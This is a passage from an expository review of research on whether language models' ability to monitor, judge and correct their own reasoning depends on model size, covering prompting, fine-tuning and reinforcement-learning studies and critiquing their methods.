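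It is also unclear what the probes detected. The researchers produced each state by changing the instructions. To vary the model's idea of its audience, for example, they asked it to explain something either to a PhD researcher in technical terms or to a five-year-old in simple words. A probe could tell these prompts apart by their wording, even if the model represented nothing about itself. In the 30-billion-parameter model, a probe could detect one state perfectly after the first of 48 layers, which is more consistent with detecting the wording than with self-assessment by the model.

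The researchers reply that the directions found by the probes also affect behaviour. Adding the 14-billion-parameter model's direction for confidence in its own ability raised its score on school mathematics from 25% to 44%. This is good evidence that the direction matters, but not that the ability appears at a threshold. The average effect of adding the six directions was 0.06 in the smallest model, 0.17 at 14 billion parameters, 0.18 at 30 billion and 0.47 at 235 billion. It hardly changed between 14 and 30 billion, where detectability rose most.

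### Results that don't follow size

Some tests show no consistent benefit from model size. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour without working through it first. For example, a model had to predict a particular word of its reply to a prompt, or which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after thinking at length. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models did, which suggests they have some private information.

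Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 67% on the benchmark, while Hermes 4, with 405 billion, averaged 56%. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 65%, close to GPT-4o's 66%. Nearly every model scored above 90% on one of the four tasks, so the averages understate the differences on the other three. Llama 3.3 scored 60% and Hermes 4 scored 38% when asked to predict a word of their own replies.

Training a model to reason can make it worse at assessing itself. Liu and colleagues describe experiments by Sha and colleagues in which long chains of reasoning improved answers but made the models' confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right. Small models that learned from the reasoning of larger ones also got worse at judging their own answers. In some model families, the smallest reasoning model was the best at judging itself. Sha and colleagues suggest that longer solutions are harder to evaluate.

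These experiments used only tasks that involve manipulating digits, so the result may not apply to proofs or computer programs. Part of the effect could also come from the measurement, since Ackerman found that models in thinking mode usually ended up almost certain of their answers, which leaves little variation in confidence to measure. Still, Liu and colleagues cite separate research finding that reasoning models were no better than others at predicting whether they would succeed at a task.

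As Liu and colleagues point out, the few results behind the overall trend with size also come from unrelated tasks. A better test would use one family of models with identical post-training and measure monitoring separately from task skill. The OLMo results suggest it should also compare the models at each stage of post-training, since a single stage gave one model the ability to detect injections.

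## Prompting and training models of different sizes to judge and correct themselves

The most direct way to look for a crossover scale is to apply the same prompt or training method to models of several sizes and see which improve. Researchers started with prompts, which are easy to try.

### Asking models to reconsider

An early result suggested a threshold. In 2023, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that prompting models to avoid stereotypes and discrimination began to make their answers less biased at 22 billion parameters. The prompts usually worked better in larger models and after more training on human feedback. The researchers suggested that models of this size could both follow instructions and grasp concepts such as stereotyping. Models could do this without noticing their own mistakes, because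 the prompt told them which fault to avoid.

Prompting models to review their own reasoning worked less well. Later in 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that even leading models seldom improved their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. Reitich's GPT-4 example is one such case. Some earlier successes had depended on researchers using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

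Whether reflection helps can depend more on the task than on the model. In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (2024), prompting models to reflect raised their scores on TruthfulQA but lowered them on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. This happened with both ChatGPT and a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Reflection helped more when the first answer was wrong and when the question was hard, as the self-correction formula predicts.

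Liu and colleagues mention a "capacity threshold" of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which comes from Advani's *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026). That paper covers only three models, all in this size range, so it can't locate a threshold. Advani conjectures that all three fall below one, and that reflection might start to help somewhere above 40 billion parameters.

Advani had the models answer questions normally or with an instruction to either critique their reasoning or verify each step. Three other language models then scored the steps. The two instructions lowered the scores in 78% of conditions, but only by about 0.15 standard deviations on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random piece of reasoning written with either instruction would score higher than one written without it about 46% of the time.

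Advani argues that small models only imitate reflection and introduce new errors as they do so. After self-critique, fabricated facts rose from 25.2% to 27.2% of errors, and invalid inferences from 14.3% to 16.7%. These shares could have risen without any new errors, because calculation errors fell from 60.3% to 56.1% of the total.

Models of the same size can also respond differently to the same prompt. *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) tested a prompt that makes a model plan its solution, monitor its work and evaluate the result. On school mathematics problems, the prompt cut the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 80.7% to 69.6%, while an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed at about 92%. Qwen3's developers had trained it to reason at length before answering, which may explain the difference, but a comparison of two models can't establish this.

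The prompt did improve Llama 3's score on a test of finding and correcting errors, from 52.9% to 68.1%. But asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 75.0%, so the metacognitive structure added nothing there. Human evaluators found that Qwen3 recovered from half of its errors with the structured prompt and from 16% with the others. The error rates imply that these percentages come from only about 24 and 43 errors, respectively.

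In *Mirroring the Mind*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a metacognitive prompt on Qwen3 models of three sizes, and the result depended on the metric. On HotpotQA, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's exact-match score fell from 49.6% to 41.4%, but the share of its answers that another language model judged correct rose from 73.2% to 76.7%. Averaged over three tests, the share judged correct fell by 1.4 points at 0.6 billion parameters, rose by 2.6 at 1.7 billion and fell by 0.6 at 4 billion, so there was no size in these averages above which the prompt consistently helped.

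### Choosing among a model's own answers

Self-critique combines several skills. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, isolated one of them, judging. They studied a method of self-improvement with four steps:

1. Sample: the model answers each question many times (128 in their experiments).
2. Judge: the same model scores each of its answers.
3. Filter: the researchers discard the answers with low scores.
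4. Retrain: they fine-tune the model on the remaining answers.

The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers that survive the filter minus the accuracy of all the answers. Suppose that half of a model's answers to a question are right, and that it accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, 40 right and 20 wrong ones survive. Accuracy rises from 50% to 67%, so the gap is 17 percentage points. In general, if a is the accuracy, s the share of right answers that the model accepts and t the share of wrong ones, then

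gap = as/(as + (1 − a)t) − a

This is positive whenever s is greater than t, so selection is safer than self-correction, which can make right answers wrong even if the model judges better than chance.

An accurate model has little room to improve, so Song and colleagues also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gap on each question by the share of wrong answers. In the example, the relative gap is 33%. They measured both gaps in seven model families, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and no post-training. The table shows the results for Qwen 1.5 on school mathematics problems. In one method of judging, the model writes a short justification and a score from 1 to 10. In the other, the researchers use the probability that the model gives to the word "Correct".

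| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap, written score (points) | Relative gap, written score | Relative gap, probability of "Correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% | −1.6% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% | 15.8% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% | −15.5% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% | −6.7% |
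| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% | 18.7% |

When models write out their scores, the relative gap tends to rise with scale. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, though the fit is rough because the gap dips at 7 billion parameters. There is no steady trend when the score is instead the probability of "Correct". The trend also disappeared in two of the three post-trained model families they tested, and developers usually apply metacognitive training to post-trained models.

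The absolute gap barely grows because two effects offset each other. When Song and colleagues had models judge each other's answers, larger models judged better, but their own errors were harder to catch.

These results support the claim that larger models have more metacognitive ability before anyone trains them for it. The evidence for a minimum size is weaker. Song and colleagues write that small models can't improve themselves, and name three models for which nearly every way of judging gave a gap of zero or less. Their detailed results support this for only one, the smallest Qwen 1.5 model. With the probability of "Correct" and a suitable cutoff, a Qwen 2 model with 0.5 billion parameters gained 4.6 points and Llama 2 with 7 billion gained 2.3. With a different cutoff, the same Qwen 2 model lost 6.6 points. Any minimum size therefore depends on the model family and the way of judging.

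The relative gap can change smoothly with compute and still have a floor. Suppose the gap is 10% for a model trained with 10²³ FLOP and shrinks by 5 points with each tenfold cut in compute. It reaches zero at 10²¹ FLOP, and stays there if smaller models accept right and wrong answers equally often. The curve then bends at 10²¹ FLOP but doesn't jump. A researcher with several models above the bend could extrapolate in both directions, but one with models only below it would measure a gap of zero for each and couldn't tell where the rise begins.

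The floor also varies by task. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, Qwen 2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters had gaps of about zero, while the 72-billion-parameter model had a gap of 17 points, as its accuracy rose from 9% to 26%. This may be partly because the smaller models produced few right answers to select. But the 7-billion-parameter model got 2.1% of its answers right, and a judge as good as the one in the earlier example would have raised this to about 4%. It gained nothing, so its judging must also have been poor.

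Size was not enough either. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Llama 3 models had slightly negative gaps on the same puzzles. Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining text contains many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking sudoku.

Retraining Qwen 1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters reduced the gap almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in every size. After the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had improved by more than the filter could explain, because they had learned to write their answers in the required format. This could easily be mistaken for better reasoning.

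### Checking facts

No model gained even one point from selecting among its answers to trivia questions, although the largest Qwen 2 model answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues attribute this to a model needing the same knowledge to check a fact as to produce it.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a gap between recognising facts and producing them. They fine-tuned models from four families on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. Each family had one model with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. At both sizes, the models learned to recognise a correct statement of a fact before they could produce the fact themselves. Larger models learned both skills faster. More training usually closed the gap, but one 3.8-billion-parameter model still had it at the end.

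The two results are compatible because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, while Song and colleagues' models judged their own. When a model generates a wrong answer, it often also rates that answer as plausible. The gap also appears mainly for facts that a model has half learned, so a test that mixes familiar and unknown facts could hide it in the average.

For this kind of monitoring, exposure to the fact seems to matter more than size. Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in leading commercial models when they asked the models about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. When little had been written about an event, the models could neither recognise nor state the right figure. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with still more they could state it.

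### Teaching small models to monitor themselves

If size limits what training can achieve, small models should fail even when trained on examples made to teach the skill. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) tested this with a task much like Rubin and colleagues', in which a model has to identify which of several sentences it was processing when the researchers disturbed its internal activity.

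They first tested six untrained models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. With five sentences, where guessing is right 20% of the time, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters reached about 65% and 88% accuracy under the best conditions. The 1-billion-parameter model did no better than chance. These results alone would suggest that the ability requires 2 or 3 billion parameters.

Hahami and colleagues then fine-tuned the three Llama models on a version with ten sentences, where guessing is right 10% of the time. The disturbance was the pattern of activity for a concept, such as "satellites", in some training runs and random noise in others. The table shows accuracy at detecting concepts, averaged over disturbances of different strengths at different layers.

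| Parameters | Before training | After training with noise | After training with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9.6% | 14.9% | 60.6% |
| 3 billion | 14.4% | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8 billion | 16.8% | 16.8% | 28.3% |

The smallest model, which had failed completely before training, ended with the highest average. Under its best conditions, its score rose from 15.4% to 100%. This is strong evidence against the claim that only larger models can learn this kind of monitoring. It doesn't show that small models are better at introspection, because the two larger models had already scored 100% under their best conditions before training.

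It is less clear how far the skill generalises. Hahami and colleagues also asked the models which of two sentences had received the stronger disturbance, a task the models had not been trained on. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy under the best conditions rose from 49.9% to 100%, which is better evidence of transfer.

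In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to predict how much probability they would give to the right option in a multiple-choice question. On topics left out of the training, the correlation between predicted and actual probability rose from 0.04 to 0.73, and every model improved. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the untrained models stated their confidence in words and the trained ones used an added output layer.

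The predictions followed accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but on less similar ones they followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favours a single option. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 97% and each of the other three 1%, its consistency is 0.88 on Yax and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, but its accuracy is 1%. A model that relies on consistency will be confident about exactly the errors it makes every time.

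The ability to track consistency appeared early in training and carried over to other subjects, while the ability to track accuracy appeared later and mostly did not carry over. Models above 14 billion parameters might learn something more general, but the experiment did not include any. Researchers have now taught three kinds of monitoring to models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, including Park and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, which learned to report whether it knew an answer.

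### Whether training improves the answers

A model might learn to monitor itself without solving more problems. Wang and colleagues seemed to find this when they fine-tuned models on self-critiques. The training barely raised the smallest model's score but helped the two larger ones.

The pattern is less clear with a better comparison. Wang and colleagues also trained copies of each model on an equal amount of data made from its own correct solutions. The models trained on critiques scored higher than these copies by 0.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.6 at 7 billion and 1.2 at 14 billion. For another 1.5-billion-parameter model, the difference was 1.2 points, the same as at 14 billion. Differences this small could be partly due to chance, but they don't show that the method works only in the larger models.

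Kim and colleagues found the opposite of a crossover. They wanted to prevent errors like one a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made when asked to name the child of Caroline LeRoy's spouse. The model correctly identified her husband, Daniel Webster, and his son Fletcher, but then rejected Fletcher because he came from an earlier marriage, although the question did not exclude such children.

A model with 120 billion parameters wrote examples of reasoning that included planning, monitoring, self-correction and verification. Smaller models were fine-tuned on these examples and then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The table shows the share of correct answers on MuSiQue, a test harder than the training questions.

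| Method | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.2% | 40.5% | 57.7% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 34.9% | 49.9% | 61.3% |
| Metacognitive examples, then reinforcement learning | 45.3% | 53.5% | 63.4% |

The metacognitive examples raised the smallest model's score by about 10 points, the middle one's by 4 and the largest one's by 2. The smallest model also had the largest percentage drop in errors. The same model wrote the examples and judged the answers, which could bias the scores, but the smallest model also gained the most under exact-match scoring.

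The gain in accuracy may not have come from the metacognitive content. Kim and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the large model's ordinary reasoning, and it did slightly better, with 66.6% right. But its responses averaged 5,450 tokens, compared with 485 for the model trained on metacognitive examples, and 285 of its responses exceeded the length limit. Metacognitive training therefore improved the model's control over when to stop, but apparently not its accuracy. Kim and colleagues made this comparison only at 4 billion parameters, so the smaller models may also have benefited mainly from copying a much better reasoner.

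*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* provides the strongest evidence for a crossover. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on just 29 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek R1, a model known for checking and revising its work. The 32-billion-parameter model improved substantially. The models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved slightly or got worse, even though they got better at predicting the text of similar examples.

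One possible explanation is that a larger model can learn more from the same examples because it has more parameters to adjust. To test this, the researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter model again, adjusting only 0.03% as many parameters as before, and it still improved a lot. They conclude that the larger model may already have had much of the ability, and that the examples elicited it.

This result supports the claim that some training improves performance only in larger models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of metacognitive training, because the examples taught general reasoning as well as self-checking. The model size at which training starts to help could be anywhere between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and that range applies to training with 29 examples.

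### Other explanations for failure in small models

Weak instruction following could explain why prompts fail in small models. Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation for an experiment in which smaller models responded less to metacognitive prompts, and it fits Ganguli's account of moral self-correction. If the explanation is right, training should work where prompting fails, because a trained model doesn't need to follow a complicated prompt. Results for Kim and colleagues' smallest model fit this prediction. The metacognitive prompt lowered its MuSiQue score by 1.4 points, while training doubled the score.

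Weak instruction following doesn't explain everything, though. Hahami and colleagues' smallest model might have failed at first because it didn't understand the question, but it also needed training examples with the right kind of disturbance. Training with random noise gave it just as much practice with the question and raised its accuracy only to 14.9%.

A small model may also lack the knowledge to correct an error it has noticed. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, looked for this in eight Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. From each point where a model wrote an expression of doubt, such as "wait" or "hmm", they generated eight continuations that kept the expression and eight with all such expressions banned. Small models expressed doubt often, but it raised their chance of reaching the right answer by less than it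 did in larger models.

Lee and colleagues then interrupted solutions that were going wrong and added either a prompt to double-check or a hint with relevant information but not the answer. At points from which all eight continuations had failed, the hints helped much more than the prompts. Hints about unrelated problems did little, so the improvement didn't come simply from adding text. Points with no successful continuations were more common in science than in mathematics, as one would expect if missing knowledge were the problem.

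Eight failures don't prove that a model lacks the knowledge to succeed. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all eight 43% of the time. Small models also made worse use of the hints than larger ones did, so missing knowledge is only part of the explanation.

Training can partly compensate for missing knowledge. Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to recognise when it could not make progress and to request information from a stronger model, without passing on the problem itself. Its chance of solving a hard problem at least once in eight attempts rose from 21% to 46%, compared with 42% for a 14-billion-parameter model without this training. The small model had learned when to request information and what to request, though much of the knowledge came from the stronger model.

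Another possible explanation is unsuitable training data. Wang and colleagues' models learned from their own critiques, and the filter checked only whether the verdict was right. A model that guessed would get about half its verdicts right, and all of those critiques would pass, however bad their reasoning. Weak models would therefore tend to learn from worse examples. Two results fit this explanation. Kim and colleagues' smallest model gained a lot from examples by a much stronger model, and another 1.5-billion-parameter model improved when Wang and colleagues rewarded it for the quality of its reflections, as judged by a stronger model. However, Lee and colleagues cite research in which small models had trouble learning from much stronger teachers, so better examples may not always help.

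Finally, a small model may have had too little training. According to *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could already reflect on its reasoning in mathematics, code, language and logic after 198 billion tokens of pretraining, or about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The ability improved with more pretraining. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ in how well they reflect because one was trained on more text.

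The amount of fine-tuning also matters, which may explain why 29 examples did so little for small models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues started from had been trained on a far larger set of DeepSeek R1's outputs. It solved 29% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning without such examples solved 15%. A method that needs a 32-billion-parameter model with 29 examples might work on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with many thousands.

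## Reinforcement learning and the appearance of self-checking

In the fine-tuning experiments, models learned to check their work by imitating examples. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaces the examples with a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the model's code on test cases. Some models trained this way have still started to check and revise their work, including a few with 3 billion parameters or fewer.

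### How a reward for right answers can reinforce checking

Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and checks its work in 4 of the attempts. Two of those 4 end in the right answer, compared with 3 of the other 12. The average score is 5/16, or about 0.31. Subtracting that average gives each right attempt a credit of 0.69 and each wrong one −0.31. The credit averages 0.19 for attempts with a check and −0.06 for those without. Training therefore makes checking more common, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

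If a share v of attempts include a check, and checking raises the chance of a right answer by d, the average credit is (1 − v)d for attempts with a check and −vd for the rest. If v is zero, there is no checking to reinforce. If d is negative, because the model changes more right answers to wrong than wrong to right, training discourages checking. This kind of training could therefore have a crossover scale if small models check their work too rarely or too badly.

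Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the model also has to solve the problem sometimes, because attempts that all fail earn no credit. They tested base models (pretrained but not post-trained) with 1.5 billion to several hundred billion parameters. All of them could solve some of 500 mathematics problems within eight attempts.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

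The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning because human-written solutions often leave out reflection and verification. They rewarded the model only for correct answers and for following a format that puts reasoning before the answer.

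Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its responses got much longer. Ten words that the researchers associated with reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment", a phrase the model had used when it stopped to re-examine its algebra.

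The surge is weaker evidence of a sudden change in the model than it seems. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. Longer responses can also contain more of any word, including "but" and "however", which were on the list of reflective words.

Liu and colleagues found that the training algorithm itself can favour longer responses. It divides the credit for a response by the number of tokens, so a wrong answer with a credit of −0.3 is penalised by 0.0003 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only a quarter as much if it has 4,000. This can train a model to write longer wrong answers, so longer responses alone don't show that the model has learned to reflect.

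The run produced about 5.3 million attempts. A behaviour that the base model showed once in 1,000 attempts would have appeared thousands of times, even if it never became more common, while one it showed once in a billion would probably never have appeared. Training could still build a rare behaviour gradually from simpler ones, so the starting rate isn't a strict limit.

DeepSeek also compared two ways of training a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-32B. One was direct reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The other was distillation, which here meant supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had produced mainly with its larger reasoning models.

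| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Distillation did better on every test. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the large model, which had already found the useful ways of reasoning. Still, it suggests that a model may be too small to efficiently discover a way of reasoning but large enough to copy it.

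### Small reproductions

The Tom's Hardware article *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30* describes TinyZero, a project led by Jiayi Pan at the University of California, Berkeley. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model to play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Pan reported that a model with 0.5 billion parameters only guessed a solution and stopped, while models with 1.5 billion or more learned to search for solutions, check them and revise them.

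Self-checking is unusually easy to learn in Countdown. Four numbers, used once each, allow at most 7,680 combinations of order, operations and brackets, and many of those are equivalent. To check a candidate, the model only has to compare its result with the target in the prompt. Checking a proof requires knowing which steps are valid, and can be as hard as solving the original problem. The figure of 1.5 billion parameters therefore applies to one family of models on one game.

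A broader set of experiments gave a different lower limit. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models on about 8,000 mathematics problems each, rewarding only right answers. They used GPT-4o to label behaviours such as verification in the models' responses. The table shows six of the models, with scores averaged over six mathematics tests.

| Base model | Average score | Checking during training |
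|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 12.1% → 20.9% | Grew noticeably |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 5.3% → 18.6% | Stayed rare |
| DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | 11.3% → 29.2% | Grew three- to fourfold |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 40.3% → 55.2% | Common from the start |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 27.6% → 49.6% | Rose from almost 0% to about 50% of responses |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 45.9% → 61.9% | Common from the start |

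Checking increased even in the smallest model, and three models with 7 billion parameters each followed a different pattern. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's score rose even though it didn't learn to check its work, so a higher score doesn't show that a model has learned to do so. Some of its longer responses were gibberish in a mixture of languages.

Results can differ even between projects that start from the same model. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) lists two attempts to train the same 2-billion-parameter model to reason about images, only one of which produced an aha moment.

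### Two models of the same size

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why such differences arise. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, to play Countdown, using the same reinforcement learning for 250 steps. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. It finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with 30% for Llama.

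The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' responses: verifying results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. During training, Qwen's verification and backtracking increased, while Llama hardly developed them.

To test whether these behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had used them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now improved at least as much as Qwen. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened the other two, as we would expect if only the first two helped with this game.

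Two control experiments support this result. The first used examples with either no reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length as the real solutions. Llama reached only about 30% to 35%, so extra length was not enough. The second used solutions that contained the right behaviours but ended in wrong answers. Llama did as well after these as after correct solutions, so it had not just learned the answers from a stronger model.

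Fine-tuning on Countdown might teach a method that works only on Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general data. Verification and backtracking were rare even in collections of mathematical web pages. They therefore selected pages that contained these behaviours, had a 32-billion-parameter model rewrite them as questions with worked solutions, and continued Llama's pretraining on the result. After reinforcement learning, Llama again performed about as well as Qwen. A control version of Llama, trained on rewritten pages with few of these behaviours, improved much less.

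These experiments are strong evidence against size alone being the cause. Llama's parameter count stayed the same throughout, and the researchers got it to succeed where it had failed by changing only its data. The enriched text came to 8.3 million tokens, while Llama's original pretraining used up to 9 trillion, about a million times as many. Data could also have the opposite effect, since Qwen stopped exploring the useful behaviours after fine-tuning on examples without reasoning.

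Size may still help. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters generally showed more of the behaviours than the 3-billion-parameter one, though it rarely backtracked. Larger models also contributed indirectly by writing or rewriting the training examples. The final test was always Countdown, so it isn't clear that the same training would teach a 3-billion-parameter model to check proofs.

### Whether the behaviour is new

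Reinforcement learning might create self-checking in a base model that never does it, or it might only make existing self-checking more common. In the second case, training can work only if the base model already checks itself sometimes.

Evidence from base models favours the second view. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base and found that it wrote things like "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports occasional self-reflection in a base model with only 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek acknowledges that its pretraining text contained many examples of reasoning, along with web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models.

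Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined 18 reinforcement learning runs on base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters that almost never used the word "wait". Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" became noticeably more common in only one run. By contrast, 13 of 14 models picked up the word from fine-tuning on reasoning examples.

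Training data affected how often these models wrote "wait" more than size did. A 3-billion-parameter base model whose pretraining included reasoning data wrote it about 4 times per 1,000 tokens, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model never wrote it in more than 400,000 tokens. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the rate rose from 0.04 to 4 per 1,000 tokens during a late stage of pretraining that included reasoning examples. Reinforcement learning later raised it from about 5 to 13.

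A model can check its work without writing "wait". In the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, Kou and colleagues found almost no use of the word, while Zeng and colleagues found checking in about half of responses. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, the model really did check its solution, substituting it into the original expression and trying another possibility when it failed. However, GPT-4o labelled the responses, and Kou and colleagues found that labels from AI judges can show the opposite trend to human labels. People would have to label the Mistral model's responses to settle how much of the increase in checking is real.

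Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, make the broadest argument that nothing new appears. They use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models did better after reinforcement learning when k was 1, but their base models did better when k was large. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

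| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training made the model much more reliable on problem A but eliminated the rare approach that solved problem B. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. They concluded that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, whereas distillation can add new patterns of reasoning.

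Zeng and colleagues had already published a contrary result, in which their 24-billion-parameter model scored 13 to 30 points higher than its base model at every k they tried, up to 128. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues, also cites experiments in which trained models produced solutions absent from their base models. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim.

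Pass@k with a large k can also give too much credit to guessing. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. A base model given many attempts may therefore produce the right number without correct reasoning.

The two sides may be describing different starting points. Hu and colleagues discuss experiments on artificial tasks in which reinforcement learning helped models solve new kinds of problems if fine-tuning had first taught them the individual skills, but not if they had learned from complete solutions. Reinforcement learning might therefore combine skills a model already has without creating new ones. A base model would then need the parts of self-checking, such as recalculating a step and comparing two results, but wouldn't need to use them together already.

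In practice, the distinction is partly a matter of degree. A model that goes from checking one answer in 1,000 to checking half of them is much more useful, even if this counts as elicitation.

### Most reflections confirm the first answer

Frequent checking is useful only if it catches mistakes. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how often checking does this in eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They located each point in a solution where the model reached a possible answer, and defined a reflection as the text between one possible answer and the next.

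More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged. In most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The pattern held in every model, including the largest, so there was no sign of a scale above which reflection mostly corrects errors.

Self-checking may still be useful despite this result. If the first answer is usually right, most checks should confirm it. Kang and colleagues' definition also leaves out mistakes that a model catches before it reaches its first answer, and a model that checks each step would have fewer mistakes left to fix at the end. But the result means that researchers can't count reflections and assume they explain a model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues similarly found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses with self-reflection were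 not necessarily more accurate.

Kang and colleagues also studied reflections as training data. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on solutions cut off after the first possible answer or after later ones, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on solutions with six possible answers scored about 4 points higher than those trained on solutions with one. Unexpectedly, nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, with only 0.3 points from later corrections. The researchers suggest that the longer solutions showed the models more ways to approach each problem. Metacognitive training can therefore improve a model's answers without improving its ability to correct them.

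### Rewarding self-correction directly

Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already tried to train models directly to correct their own answers in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their method, SCoRe, has a model answer a problem and then try again without being told whether its first answer was right.

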